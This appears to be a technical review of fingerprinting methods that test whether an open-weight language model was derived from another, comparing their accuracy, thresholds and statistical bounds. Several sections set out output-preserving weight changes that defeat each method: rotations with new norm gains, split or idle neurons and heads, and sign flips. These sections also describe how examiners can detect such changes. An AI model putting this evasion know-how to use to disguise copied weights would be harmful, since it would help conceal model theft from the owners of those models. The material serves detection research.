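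In 2023, HuRef's invariant terms clearly separated derived models from independent ones. Zeng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with the same ten derived and four independent models they had used for raw cosine similarity. The derived models scored between 0.9135 and 0.9995, and the independent ones between 0.0003 and 0.0316. The two lowest derived scores belonged to Chinese-Alpaca and Chinese-LLaMA, the only models in the set that had gone through long continued pretraining.

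Later tests use more pairs. The newest comes from *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a program that checks a published model against a database of 37 base models without downloading the whole file. The program reads about half a million weights from each matrix, at positions that depend only on the matrix's type, layer and size, so it samples two models of the same shape at the same positions. From these samples it computes the raw cosine, the spread of the weights in each layer and approximate singular values. It also compares norm gains and biases. A formula turns the four results into a probability of descent.

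The main tests compare as follows:

| Method | Derived pairs | Other pairs | Threshold | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef's terms (2023) | 10 | 4 | none needed | 0 |
| AWM | 60 | 90 | above 0.015 | 0 |
| GhostSpec, main score | 39 | 16 | 0.85 | 1 |
| GhostSpec, correlation score | 39 | 16 | 0.61 | 2 |
| SELF | 15 | 65 | distance below 24 | 0 |
| Trace | 20 | 37 | between 0.930 and 0.997 | 0 |
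| modelDNA | 13 | 107 | probability of 0.90 | 0 |

The derived models in AWM's tests were produced in six ways: fine-tuning, long continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, adding input types such as images, pruning, and upcycling (expanding a model into several parallel expert networks). Zeng and colleagues report that AWM achieved perfect scores on every classification measure and that each computation took under 30 seconds on one consumer NVIDIA 3090 graphics card.

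Wang and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.9867 and 0.9730 for GhostSpec. The F1 score averages the share of pairs called derived that really are derived and the share of derived pairs that the method finds. With this many pairs, these scores correspond to one and two errors, respectively.

Of Trace's 37 other pairs, 27 have independent origins and 10 contain two models from the same series, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, which share a training recipe but supposedly no weights.

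### How reliable are the labels?

The labels "derived" and "independent" mostly depend on what developers report. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models, lets uploaders name a base model but doesn't check the entry, and over 60 per cent of its models have no documented parent. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore accept a parent only if the publishing organisation's documentation confirms it.

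One of the same-series labels looks doubtful. When Chen and colleagues ran AWM on Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the pair scored 0.6665, while the other nine same-series pairs scored 0.084 or less. The most likely explanation is that Mixtral inherited weights from Mistral-7B, which would mean that AWM scored the pair correctly and the pair was mislabeled.

A model in a real dispute may have no reliable label as derived or independent. Under GhostSpec, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and one of its fine-tuned versions, but Huawei has denied that its model derives from Qwen. Wang and colleagues call the result a potential connection that needs further evidence. It can't count towards the method's accuracy, because nobody outside Huawei knows whether the model derives from Qwen.

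### Which derived models are hard to recognise?

Light fine-tuning causes no trouble for any of these methods. Long continued training and pruning are harder. Zhang and Zheng list scores for descendants of Llama-2-7B, though they copied the HuRef scores from the *REEF* paper instead of running the method again. For SELF, a smaller distance means a closer match:

| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | HuRef's terms | SELF distance |
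|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (370 million further tokens) | 0.9949 | 0.86 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 (13 billion) | 0.4996 | 1.21 |
| CodeLlama (500 billion) | 0.2550 | 12.66 |
| Llemma (700 billion) | 0.2257 | 12.71 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, pruned only | 0.4927 | 23.25 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, pruned and trained further | 0.3512 | 16.81 |

HuRef's terms lose most of their similarity under heavy training, which makes derived models harder to distinguish from independent ones. Independent models all scored near zero in 2023, but Chen and colleagues measured 0.3846 for Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which different companies trained. This is higher than the score of CodeLlama, a real descendant, so no single threshold would classify both pairs correctly. The other 26 independent pairs all scored below 0.09, and AWM gave only 0.0083 for the DeepSeek pair, so shared weights are an unlikely explanation for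 its high HuRef score. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the outlier.

An examiner can still use HuRef's terms to find which of several known base models is closest to a given model, because this needs no threshold. In HuRef's test of this task, the closest base was the correct one for all 48 derived models.

SELF comes closest to failing on the pruned Sheared-Llama, whose distance of 23.25 is just under the threshold of 24. The nearest independent pair in the same set, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, is at 34.53. On this set alone, a threshold of 29 would seem safer, but when Zhang and Zheng tried thresholds from 22 to 33 on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models, accuracy was highest at 24. Raising the threshold lowers accuracy only if it causes independent pairs to be classified as derived, so LeafBench must contain independent pairs with distances below 33, closer than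 any in their own set.

GhostSpec also gave pruned models its lowest scores. The further-trained Sheared-Llama-1.3B scored 0.8886, against a threshold of 0.85. Llemma's main score was 0.9532, but its correlation score was only 0.7595.

A merged model is easy to recognise when each parent contributes a lot. SELF found distances of about 2.1 between EvoLLM-JP-7B and each of its three parents. On LeafBench, SELF and the other methods in the comparison missed dot-v2.7, which contains only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

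Bin Adil and Aamir can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Averaging whole files also averages the samples that modelDNA takes from them, so least squares can recover the proportions. For Monarch-7B, whose developer published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The examiner has to name the candidate parents first, and the weights must still be in their original positions.

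### Methods compared on the same pairs

Scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other, since each set of model pairs has its own easy and hard cases. Three of the papers ran several methods on the same pairs.

On LeafBench, Zhang and Zheng compared SELF with HuRef's terms and with *REEF*, which compares activations:

| Method | AUC | Best accuracy | Derived pairs found at 1% false matches |
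|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 0.986 | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| HuRef's terms | 0.987 | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| REEF | 0.878 | 89.4% | 62.7% |

The AUC is the probability that a random derived pair scores as more similar than a random independent one. SELF and HuRef's terms perform equally on this measure, but SELF does better when the examiner allows few false matches, which is the setting that matters for an accusation of copying.

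Chen and colleagues tested AWM, HuRef's terms, Trace and a fourth method, which correlates the spread of the weights across layers, on 57 pairs of models. All four methods gave derived pairs scores close to 1. AWM separated these most cleanly from independent pairs, which scored between 0.0003 and 0.0084 on it. Independent pairs scored up to 0.62 on Trace and up to 0.956 on the spread method, so the spread method has much less room for a threshold between derived and independent pairs.

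The paper presents AWM's inability to distinguish same-series pairs from independent ones as a weakness (AUC 0.256, against 0.850 for Trace). But an examiner looking for copied weights should prefer this behaviour, because models that a company trained separately are independent even if their training recipes are similar.

Chen and colleagues describe their test as covering over 110 pairs, but half of these repeat the other half with a little random noise added to the weights. They describe Trace as stable under this noise, which is true for derived pairs, but Trace's score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029. AWM's score for those two models did not change.

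Wang and colleagues compared GhostSpec with raw cosine and three methods that need input text. Raw cosine did well on most of the fine-tuned and merged models, but it scored 0.0000 on both Sheared-Llama models, whose matrices differ in shape from Llama 2's, and 0.0204 on Camelidae-8x7B, an upcycled descendant. GhostSpec recognised all three models as derived.

### Where the papers disagree

The largest disagreement is over raw cosine. For Llama-2-7B and Llemma, Wang and colleagues report 0.5052, while Zhang and Zheng give 0.0098, copied from *REEF*. Both figures compare the same two models, so the calculations must line up the weights differently. This fits the suspicion that *REEF*'s lowest raw cosines came from a shift in the positions of the weights and not from the amount of training, but it isn't proof, because neither paper explains in detail how the files were flattened.

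The papers also differ on whether the value and output matrices help. Wang and colleagues measured the average score of related pairs minus the average score of unrelated ones. Across 28 pairs, this gap was 0.710 with the query-key product alone, 0.574 with the value-output product alone, and 0.737 with both. Zhang and Zheng measured the distance of the closest unrelated pair minus that of the farthest related one. Their margin was 11.3 with queries and keys. With values and outputs it was −8.1, which means that no distance threshold could separate all the related pairs from the unrelated ones. With both, it was 7.7.

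These results are compatible, since a quantity can improve the average while making the worst case worse. The worst case matters more for a method that has to avoid false accusations.

Zhang and Zheng found a similar difference between layers. The first eight layers gave a margin of 11.3, the middle eight −1.0 and the last eight −10.3. HuRef's first version uses only the last two layers, which may partly explain why its scores fall so far for CodeLlama and Llemma.

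Reported *REEF* scores probably disagree because they were computed on different text. Wang and colleagues report 0.27 for Llama-2-7B and the unrelated OPT-6.7B. Zhang and Zheng got between 0.24 and 0.60 for the same pair, depending on which of five datasets they ran through the models. Measures computed from the weights alone avoid this problem.

### Did anyone alter the test models?

Nearly all the models in these tests are public and nobody tried to disguise them, so their scores show how a measure responds to further training but not to a deliberate change of coordinates. For example, HuRef's terms gave little indication that Vicuna was related to Llama 2 after Zhu and colleagues rotated Vicuna's residual stream and chose new norm gains.

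The next table lists the symmetries that each method's developers applied to their test models:

| Method | Symmetries applied | Stream rotation with new norm gains? |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef's terms | none in the 2023 comparison | not by the developers; Zhu and colleagues did it later |
| AWM | none among the six kinds of change | no |
| GhostSpec | reordered neurons; rotations and scalings inside attention (Llama 2) | no |
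| SELF | reordered stream coordinates; invertible matrices between queries and keys (OPT-1.3B) | no |
| Trace and subspaces | none among the listed robustness tests | no |
| modelDNA | none | no |
| Matching test of Zhu and colleagues | rotations, new gains, reordering and rescaling | yes, on three models |

The matching test is the only one whose developers tested it against this disguise, and the query-key rotations they used leave some doubt about whether the altered models still worked.

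GhostSpec's tests with altered models are less demanding than they sound. Wang and colleagues reordered the MLP neurons of one copy of Llama-2-7B and changed the attention weights of another. GhostSpec gave both copies 0.9761, its highest possible score. But GhostSpec does not use the MLP weights, so reordering the neurons could not have affected the score.

Both copies also scored above the threshold of 0.12 that Wang and colleagues had fitted for raw cosine, with 0.3863 for the reordered copy and 0.5970 for the other. The two scores add up to 0.98, about what one would expect if each copy kept the part of the file that the other had changed. In a separate experiment that combined both kinds of change on Llama 2's chat model, GhostSpec again scored 0.9761.

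SELF's test is a sounder check of its algebra. Zhang and Zheng reordered OPT-1.3B's stream coordinates throughout the network. Separately, they multiplied the queries in its first eight layers by random invertible matrices and the keys by the inverse transposes of those matrices. They checked that the output scores moved by less than 0.001. The fingerprint moved by at most 0.026, against a threshold of 24. But OPT is an older model that uses LayerNorm and lacks rotary positions, so the test doesn't cover the architecture of most current models.

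Bin Adil and Aamir did not disguise any of the models they tested, and they acknowledge that a permutation or rotation would defeat modelDNA's direct comparisons. They rely on singular values to counter this. In its fast mode, however, the program estimates singular values from a band of only 192 rows per matrix, and reordering the rows can change which ones fall in that band.

modelDNA does handle one harmless reordering that occurs in practice. Converting a Llama-type model to GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, rearranges the rows of its query and key matrices, and modelDNA reverses this before comparing. With the row order restored, a copy of Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight had a raw cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

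Zhang and Zheng also tried to remove SELF's fingerprint by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to increase the distance between its fingerprint and the original's. The distance was still below 17 when the model could no longer predict text acceptably. In another run, they trained the model to imitate the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. The model broke down completely, and its fingerprint remained 6.1 from Llama 2's and 52.7 from Qwen's. As with HuRef's similarity penalty, the failure of this training is not evidence that applying a symmetry to the weights would also fail.

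### What can zero errors establish?

AWM made no false match in 90 independent pairs. Suppose that its true false-match rate is p, and that the 90 pairs are independent random draws. The probability of seeing no error is then (1 − p)⁹⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

```
(1 − p)^90 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 0.033
```

The test therefore supports an upper 95 per cent bound of about 3.3 per cent on the false-match rate. An examiner often compares a suspect model with many base models. At a rate of 3.3 per cent, a search against the 37 in modelDNA's database would produce an average of 1.2 false matches.

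The same formula gives bounds of 2.8 per cent for modelDNA's 107 independent pairs and 4.5 per cent for SELF's 65. The bounds on missed copies are looser because there are fewer derived pairs. They are 4.9 per cent for AWM's 60 pairs and 21 per cent for modelDNA's 13.

All these bounds are too optimistic, because pairs that share a model are not statistically independent. A model with unusual weights can affect every pair it belongs to. SELF's 65 pairs of independent models come from 12 models, and Chen and colleagues' 27 pairs come from eight. The 107 pairs in modelDNA's benchmark come from 21 models, 13 of which descend from the other eight.

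Ninety pairs could come from as few as 14 models, since 14 models form 91 pairs. At most seven of those pairs would have no model in common, and zero errors in seven draws gives a bound of 35 per cent. This is a worst case, because the overlapping pairs add some information. AWM's real bound would lie between the two figures, depending on how many different models are in its 90 pairs.

An error count also doesn't show how far the scores are from the threshold, and that distance makes AWM's evidence much stronger than the bound alone would indicate. Its highest score for an independent pair was 0.015, while lightly trained descendants score close to 1. An independent pair would have to be quite unlike any in the test to cause a false match. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran AWM themselves, which is valuable because most of these scores come from people testing their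 own method.

The range of base models is also narrow. HuRef's ten derived models all descend from LLaMA-7B, while 30 of GhostSpec's 39 derived pairs come from Llama-2-7B and the other nine from Mistral-7B. A method could work well for these bases and less well for one with a different architecture or training recipe.

The choice of thresholds adds another bias. Wang and colleagues chose GhostSpec's thresholds to maximise the F1 score on the same 55 pairs on which they report it, and Zhang and Zheng set SELF's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on LeafBench. A threshold chosen this way will tend to do a little worse on new pairs.

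Wang and colleagues checked their thresholds on 12 new pairs from the Qwen2.5 family, at 3 and 32 billion parameters. Both scores classified all 12 correctly. The main score was at least 0.9618 for the eight derived models and at most 0.0003 for the four independent ones, so the choice of threshold hardly matters for pairs like these.

Bin Adil and Aamir avoided the problem by fitting their formula on synthetic models. The lowest score for a derived pair was then 0.9426, and the highest for an independent pair was 0.6596. But they left out two derived models that they expected the program not to classify. The program judged one of them, SOLAR-10.7B, to be no match because of its extra layers, and it abstained on the other, a compressed copy. With these two included, it recognised 13 of 15 derived models.

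## Which output-preserving changes still defeat these measures without retraining?

For a Llama-type model, only one of the measures so far holds, on paper, against every change described: products of weight matrices with the norm gains folded in. Nobody has tested it. The table below shows where the others fail. It covers exact copies and five measures:

- Raw cosine compares the matrices that the change alters, entry by entry.
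- Unfolded products are HuRef's three terms as published, which apparently pair the gate projection with the down projection.
- Folded products are the repaired terms, which include each file's own gains and pair the up projection with the down projection.
- Spectra are the singular values of GhostSpec's two attention products, without the gains.
- Neuron matching is the test by Zhu and colleagues, which pairs up the neurons twice and checks whether the pairings agree.

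"Holds" means the copy keeps its score apart from rounding, and "fails" means the change can make the copy look independent. "Proved" means the result follows from the algebra, "tested" means someone has also measured it on a real model, and "open" means it has been neither proved nor measured.

| Change | Raw cosine | Unfolded products | Folded products | Spectra | Neuron matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
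| Neuron order | fails, tested | holds, proved | holds, proved | holds, tested | holds, tested |
| Head order | fails, tested | holds, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved |
| Scale and sign of each neuron | fails, proved | fails, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved | open |
| Query-key changes | fails, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved | holds, tested | holds, proved |
| Value-output changes | fails, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved | holds, tested | holds, proved |
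| Stream permutation, gains moved along | fails, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved | holds, tested | holds, proved |
| Stream rotation, all gains one | fails, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved | holds, proved |
| New norm gains | fails, proved | fails, proved | holds, proved | fails, proved | holds, proved |
| Rotation, new gains and reordering together | fails, proved | fails, tested | holds, proved | fails, proved | holds, tested |

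Raw cosine fails in every row because it depends on each number's position in the file. A cosine over the whole file falls less because it also includes the matrices that a change leaves alone, as happened with the two altered copies in the GhostSpec tests.

Two output-preserving changes defeat the unfolded products. Flipping the signs of neurons changes the sum of gate times down, which affects only the third term. Changing the norm gains affects all three terms, because nothing in those terms cancels the gains.

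Gains also cause the failures in the spectra column, but only if their sizes change. Folding the gains first would make every entry in that column "holds".

The open cell for neuron matching concerns sign changes. Positive rescaling doesn't affect the test, because it uses cosines. If a developer flips the signs of half a block's neurons, the other half still match in both searches. The rank correlation is then about 0.5, which for 11,008 neurons gives a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The published test should fail only if nearly all the signs change, and using absolute cosines would prevent that failure too.

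The table leaves out two exceptions. In models that normalise their queries and keys, each head's query weights can be rescaled independently without changing the output, so the query-key product and its spectrum fail even after folding, although the value-output product still holds. AWM would also do worse than the alignment column shows, because its matching of stream coordinates fails under a general rotation.

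A change that defeats one of these measures makes it miss a copy. False accusation is a separate risk, and Zhu and colleagues prove that altering the suspect model cannot raise this risk for their stored-order test. The proof assumes that the source model's training treated all neuron positions alike. Every order of its neurons was then equally likely, so an independent suspect can match the actual order only by chance. The gate fingerprint of He and colleagues lacks this protection, because a developer can steer a model's fingerprint towards another model's pattern.

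### Changes that alter the shapes of the matrices

All the changes in the table keep every matrix the same size. A developer who accepts a larger file has more options, such as splitting a neuron in two or adding units that don't affect the output.

To see why splitting works, write u_j for column j of W_U and d_j for row j of W_D. Neurons with the same gate weights w multiply their contributions by the same number σ(n w), so together they add

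```
σ(n w) · n (Σ_j u_j d_j)
```

to the stream. Only the sum of the products u_j d_j matters. In a block with one input and one output, a neuron with gate weight 3, up weight 2 and down weight 1 has u·d = 2. Two neurons with gate weight 3, up weight 2 and down weights 0.4 and 0.6 do the same job, because 2·0.4 + 2·0.6 = 2. So do two neurons with up weights 5 and −3 and down weights of 1.

Measures that compare entries by position need equal shapes, so raw cosine and modelDNA's direct comparisons don't apply to a file with a different block width without trimming or padding. The stored-order test also requires equal numbers of neurons. The product terms have one row and one column per chosen token, whatever the block's width. The up-down term doesn't change when a neuron splits, because W_U W_D is the sum of u_j d_j over all neurons.

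The gate spectrum does change. If W_G has columns (3, 0) and (0, 1), its singular values are 3 and 1. Adding a second copy of the column (0, 1) changes them to 3 and 1.41.

Zhu and colleagues' neuron matching can compare blocks of different widths because it pads the narrower block with zeros. They matched all 32 blocks of Sheared-Llama-2.7B, whose MLPs have 6,912 neurons, with the 32 blocks of Llama-2-7B. But splitting a neuron in two can mislead the test if the two new up columns add up to the old one without resembling it. Matching by gate outputs then still finds the right partner, but matching by up outputs doesn't.

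Swish allows another rewrite. Because

```
Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z
```

several neurons can replace one exactly, and one of them has the opposite gate weights. The published matching would miss this partner, whose gate outputs have a cosine of −1 with the original's. Absolute cosines would find it again.

Neurons that contribute nothing are harmless to the up-down term if their up or down weights are all zero, because their product u_j d_j is then zero. A neuron with all-zero gate weights is different. Swish(0) is 0, so the neuron has no effect on the output, yet its up and down weights can hold any numbers and change W_U W_D. The folded up-down term therefore fails unless the examiner removes such neurons first. (A file of the original size can contain them too, if pruning has left some neurons idle.)

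Adding attention heads can change the query-key product without changing the model's output or the value-output product. A head contributes nothing on every input only if its W_V W_O is zero, so adding such a head leaves the value-output product unchanged. But its query and key weights can take any value, and the query-key product sums over all heads. Splitting one head into two with the same queries and keys also changes the query-key product, because the sum then includes that head twice. SELF and AWM rely entirely on queries and keys, so both are vulnerable to added heads. GhostSpec uses both products, and only its query-key product is vulnerable.

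Whole layers can also be idle. GhostSpec can skip them, and its score then depends only on the layers it matches. Neuron matching can compare every block of one model with every block of the other. SELF uses the first eight layers and HuRef's first version uses the last two, so an idle layer among those would make either method compare the wrong pairs of layers.

### Finding duplicate and idle units

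An examiner can find split neurons by looking for identical columns in W_G. Changes inside a block can reorder these columns but can't rescale them, and rotating the stream rotates both copies in the same way, so they stay identical. In random weights of Llama-2-7B's size, the closest of the 61 million pairs of gate columns in a block would have a cosine of about 0.09. Trained neurons are more alike than random ones, but ordinary training would be a poor explanation for a block with thousands of pairs whose cosine is exactly 1.

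The examiner can then add up u_j d_j within each group of identical gate columns. If the sum has rank one, a single neuron can replace the group. Opposite gate columns should also be checked.

The examiner can compare the product W_Q W_Kᵀ one head at a time, because any matrix a developer has inserted between queries and keys cancels there. Idle units are easier to find. The examiner runs varied text through the model and measures the length of the vector that each neuron, head and layer adds to the residual stream. The examiner can then remove units that never add anything.

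This cleaning has to cover both files, because the source may have idle units of its own. Cleaning is harder if training follows the change, because duplicates can diverge and the examiner then has to choose a threshold for matching them. None of the fingerprinting papers discussed here includes this step.

Extra units also make every run of the model use more memory and computation. In Llama-2-7B, each extra neuron adds 12,288 weights and each extra head adds about 2.1 million. Doubling the number of neurons in every block would add 4.3 billion weights, making the file 64 per cent larger.

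### Rounding and unusual gains

If a developer has only reordered neurons and stream coordinates and flipped signs, the copy is easy to detect. These changes don't round any weight, so sorting the absolute values of each W_G gives identical lists for the source and the copy. Even light fine-tuning removes this exact match.

Multiplying weights by a general rotation or other invertible matrix produces new values that the developer has to round. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, rounding changes a weight by at most 0.4 per cent and typically by less than 0.2 per cent. This lowers the cosine between the rounded and unrounded weights by about one part in a million, which is too little to interfere with a fingerprint.

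These changes have little effect on the output. In their tests of SELF, Zhang, Xu and Zheng ran the original and altered versions of OPT-1.3B on the same ten random tokens. Reordering the stream moved the output scores by at most 0.00008, presumably because the computer added the same numbers in a different order. Inserting invertible matrices between queries and keys moved them by 0.00007 to 0.0007 when one layer was changed, and by 0.0003 when eight were changed together. Differences this small suggest that the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and a 16-bit file would probably show larger ones. The error also grows if a matrix stretches some directions far more than others, and Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose matrices that keep the inversion stable.

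Norm gains can stand out more if they are all exactly one, have mixed signs or differ enormously in size. But ordinary gains don't rule out copying, because a developer who copies a model can keep its gains.

### Missing outliers, and why they prove little

In trained language models, a few coordinates of the stream often have far larger values than the rest. A general rotation also leaves a trace by spreading these outliers over all the coordinates, whereas a signed permutation only moves them around. For example, if the only nonzero coordinate of a vector of width 4,096 is 64, a rotation whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64 turns it into a vector whose coordinates are all 1 or −1.

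Some developers rotate models for exactly this reason. Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, and outliers make it inaccurate. Take the vector (8, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4) and suppose that we can store only whole multiples, from −7 to 7, of one step size. The step has to be about 1.14 to reach 8, so the three small values all become 0. Now rotate the vector first with

```
½ · [ 1   1   1   1 ]
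    [ 1  −1   1  −1 ]
    [ 1   1  −1  −1 ]
    [ 1  −1  −1   1 ]
```

This gives (4.25, 3.55, 4.05, 4.15), for which a step of about 0.61 is enough. Rounding and rotating back gives roughly (8.2, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3), so the small values do not become zero.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole language models. It folds the norm gains, then rotates the stream with a randomly signed Hadamard matrix (an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value, like the one above). In the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B, the input to the MLP has clear outliers in the downloaded model and none after the rotation. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, Llama-2-70B kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on the paper's benchmarks.

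Rotation has since become a mainstream approach in quantisation, according to *DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which lists several methods that learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random. DartQuant's own method learns one for a 70-billion-parameter model in about three hours on a single consumer graphics card. Learning a rotation takes gradient steps, but the part merged into the saved weights is still a symmetry of the original weights.

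A rotated file without outliers is therefore not by itself evidence of concealment. Outliers do not rule out a rotation either, because a rotation can leave some coordinates unchanged.

If a developer says that a rotation came from QuaRot, the examiner can check by fitting a rotation between the source's and the suspect's embeddings. The entries of the fitted matrix should all be close to 1/√d in size, where d is the width of the residual stream. This check doesn't work for learned rotations because they don't have this pattern.

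QuaRot, by Ashkboos and colleagues, changes the weights but also adds operations to the forward pass. Rotary positions prevent it from merging a general rotation into W_Q and W_K, so it rotates the queries and keys at runtime. It also applies Hadamard matrices before the down projection and across the heads before W_O, and the stored W_D and W_O contain the inverses. Multiplying only the stored matrices therefore gives the wrong up-down and value-output products, so the products should include the added matrices, which are known.

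### Retraining one layer at a time

Zhu and colleagues also tested a change that requires training, to see whether unknown changes might defeat neuron matching. In Vicuna, which descends from Llama-2-7B, they replaced one MLP block with a randomly initialized block twice as wide. They trained the new block for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old block's outputs on random input vectors, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then compared the new block with the corresponding block of Llama-2-7B, and repeated the experiment for each of the 32 layers.

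The matching statistic stayed tiny in every layer:

| Retrained layer | Error in imitating the old block | Matching statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strongest match) | 0.0026 | 10⁻⁶¹⁴ |
| 14 (weakest of the first 30) | 0.0066 | 10⁻³²³ |
| 32 | 0.0114 | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 31 (weakest match) | 2.313 | 10⁻²⁶ |

Layer 31 was the worst imitation, with an error almost 200 times the next largest, but even there the match was far beyond chance. This is probably because a gated block can reproduce another one closely only by learning many of the same neurons. Although the block started from new weights, it was trained on the old neurons' outputs.

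The same effect lets an examiner use training to compare models with other architectures. GPT-2's MLPs have no gate, so neuron matching doesn't apply directly. Zhu and colleagues trained a gated imitation of the first MLP in each model and matched the imitations. Comparing GPT-2 with three related models gave values between 10⁻⁷⁵ and 10⁻⁶¹, while three independent pairs gave 0.36, 0.48 and 0.77.

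The layer experiment may not rule out unlisted exact changes that would defeat the test. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that if some rewrite of an MLP preserved its output and defeated the test, training from scratch would be as likely to find that rewrite as something close to the original. This seems doubtful, because training from small random weights has no particular reason to reach a contrived solution, such as pairs of neurons with identical gate weights and large up weights that nearly cancel. A developer, however, could construct such a solution directly.

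The experiment also retrained only one layer at a time, so every other layer still came from the original. It didn't test retraining all 32 layers together, or training the new blocks to avoid a match. The computation required would not deter a developer much. With batches of 5,000 vectors, retraining each of the 32 blocks once takes roughly 50,000 times as much arithmetic as rotating the whole file, but one current graphics processor could still do it in about a day.

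## Could one function of the weights see through every change?

Products of weight matrices with the norm gains folded in ignore all the known symmetries of a Llama-type model, but they also take equal values on models that compute different functions. The up-down term, for example, does not contain the gate weights at all. An ideal fingerprint would ignore the symmetries and nothing else. Mathematicians call such a function a complete invariant:

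```
I(θ) = I(θ′)   exactly when   θ′ = T(θ) for some symmetry T
```

For a single gated MLP block, we can write down a complete invariant. Let neuron j have gate column w_j, up column u_j and down row d_j. Reordering shuffles the neurons, and rescaling turns u_j into c·u_j and d_j into d_j/c. Neither changes the unordered collection

```
{ (w_j, u_j d_j) : j = 1, …, m }
```

The matrix u_j d_j determines u_j and d_j up to the constant c, as long as neither is zero. Two blocks with the same collection of these matrices therefore differ only by reordering and rescaling. But the collection is a complete invariant only for the symmetries we thought of, and after fine-tuning no two entries match exactly.

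### Is the list of symmetries finished?

In the first version of *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues claimed that their list of changes "includes all possible attacks". Zhu and colleagues found the counterexample with new norm gains, which disproved this claim. They describe designing a test that withstands every output-preserving change as "aspirational".

Zhao and colleagues call the set of all weight settings that compute a given function the fiber of that function. They consider a list of symmetries complete if those symmetries connect any two members of every fiber. Their survey cites proofs of completeness for some simpler networks. For example, if two feedforward networks with tanh neurons compute the same function, then under known conditions they differ only in the order and signs of their neurons.

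The completeness theorems for attention do not automatically extend to a whole transformer, because a model's output shows only the combined effect of its blocks.

### Extra symmetries at special weights

A list of changes that is complete for ordinary weights can still miss some at special weights, such as those with neurons that contribute nothing or heads whose rank is too low.

Gated MLPs have a less obvious case, which follows from the identity Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z. Take a block with one input x, one output and two neurons. Both of these settings compute the same function:

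```
gate 3, −3    up 2, 2    down 1, −1:   [Swish(3x) − Swish(−3x)]·2x = 3x·2x = 6x²
gate 2, −2    up 3, 3    down 1, −1:   [Swish(2x) − Swish(−2x)]·3x = 2x·3x = 6x²
```

The two settings have the same shapes, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, because neither can change a gate weight of 3 to 2. Under the collection defined above, they would count as different blocks. The up-down product is 0 for both.

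Training is unlikely to produce such an exact pair. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which a ReLU network's chance of having no hidden symmetry rose with its width and fell with its depth. Language models are both wide and deep, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger in them.

Dead neurons also limit what a continuous invariant can distinguish. Suppose a neuron has up column u and a down row of zeros. Rescaling replaces u by c·u and leaves the zeros unchanged, so a small enough c brings u as close to zero as we like. A continuous invariant must therefore take the same value for every u, including u = 0. But no rescaling makes a nonzero u exactly zero, so no continuous function can be complete for the listed symmetries at these weights. The failure is harmless here because the neuron contributes nothing to the output, whatever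 u is.

### Sorting the neurons makes the result jump

Another approach is to pick one standard file from each orbit, called a canonical form. The examiner puts both models into this form and compares them entry by entry. For example, the examiner could remove differences in neuron order by sorting the neurons by length, longest first. If no two neurons in a block have the same length, every reordering of that block gives the same sorted file.

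The trouble starts when someone trains the copy further. Take an ungated MLP with two neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight. The neurons are (3, 1.01) and (−1, 3), with squared lengths of 10.02 and 10. A fine-tuning step lowers the 1.01 to 0.99, which reduces the first squared length to 9.98 and reverses the order:

```
sorted file before:   (3, 1.01, −1, 3)
sorted file after:    (−1, 3, 3, 0.99)

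cosine = (−3 + 3.03 − 3 + 2.97) / 20 = 0
```

Without sorting, the cosine would have been 0.99999.

Such swaps would happen often in a large block. If the lengths of Llama-2-7B's 11,008 neurons were spread evenly between 80 and 120 per cent of their average, neighbours in the sorted order would differ by about 0.004 per cent. Fine-tuning that moved each neuron's 12,288 weights by 4 per cent of their length in a random direction would typically shift the neuron's length by 0.036 per cent relative to the others, or about ten places in the order. Sorting would then pair most neurons with the wrong partners, even though the raw cosine between the original and fine-tuned weights would still be 0.999.

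A better sorting rule would still introduce jumps. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) considers methods that choose a set of orderings for each input and average over them with equal weight. If each item has more than one coordinate and no two items are identical, the only such method that never introduces a jump averages over all the orderings, which number 11,008! for one Llama-2-7B block.

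Unequal weights reduce the number of copies needed. The same paper sorts the items along many fixed directions and gives each sorted copy a weight that can fall to zero as two items approach a tie in that direction. The number of directions is roughly the number of items times the number of coordinates, or about 135 million for a Llama-2-7B block. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) also replaces the single canonical form with a weighted average over a set of forms. It notes that some canonical forms, such as those of graphs, are hard to compute.

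An examiner who has both models' weights can avoid canonical forms by matching the neurons of one model directly to those of the other. The distance that remains after the best match varies continuously with the weights. But this distance is a function of two models' weights rather than one, and searching for the best match also makes unrelated models look more alike.

### Smooth invariants have blind spots

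Sums and products of weights change continuously as the weights change. In the sorting example, multiplying each neuron's two weights and adding the results gives 0.03 before the fine-tuning step and −0.03 after it. But such a function can change too little in response to real differences.

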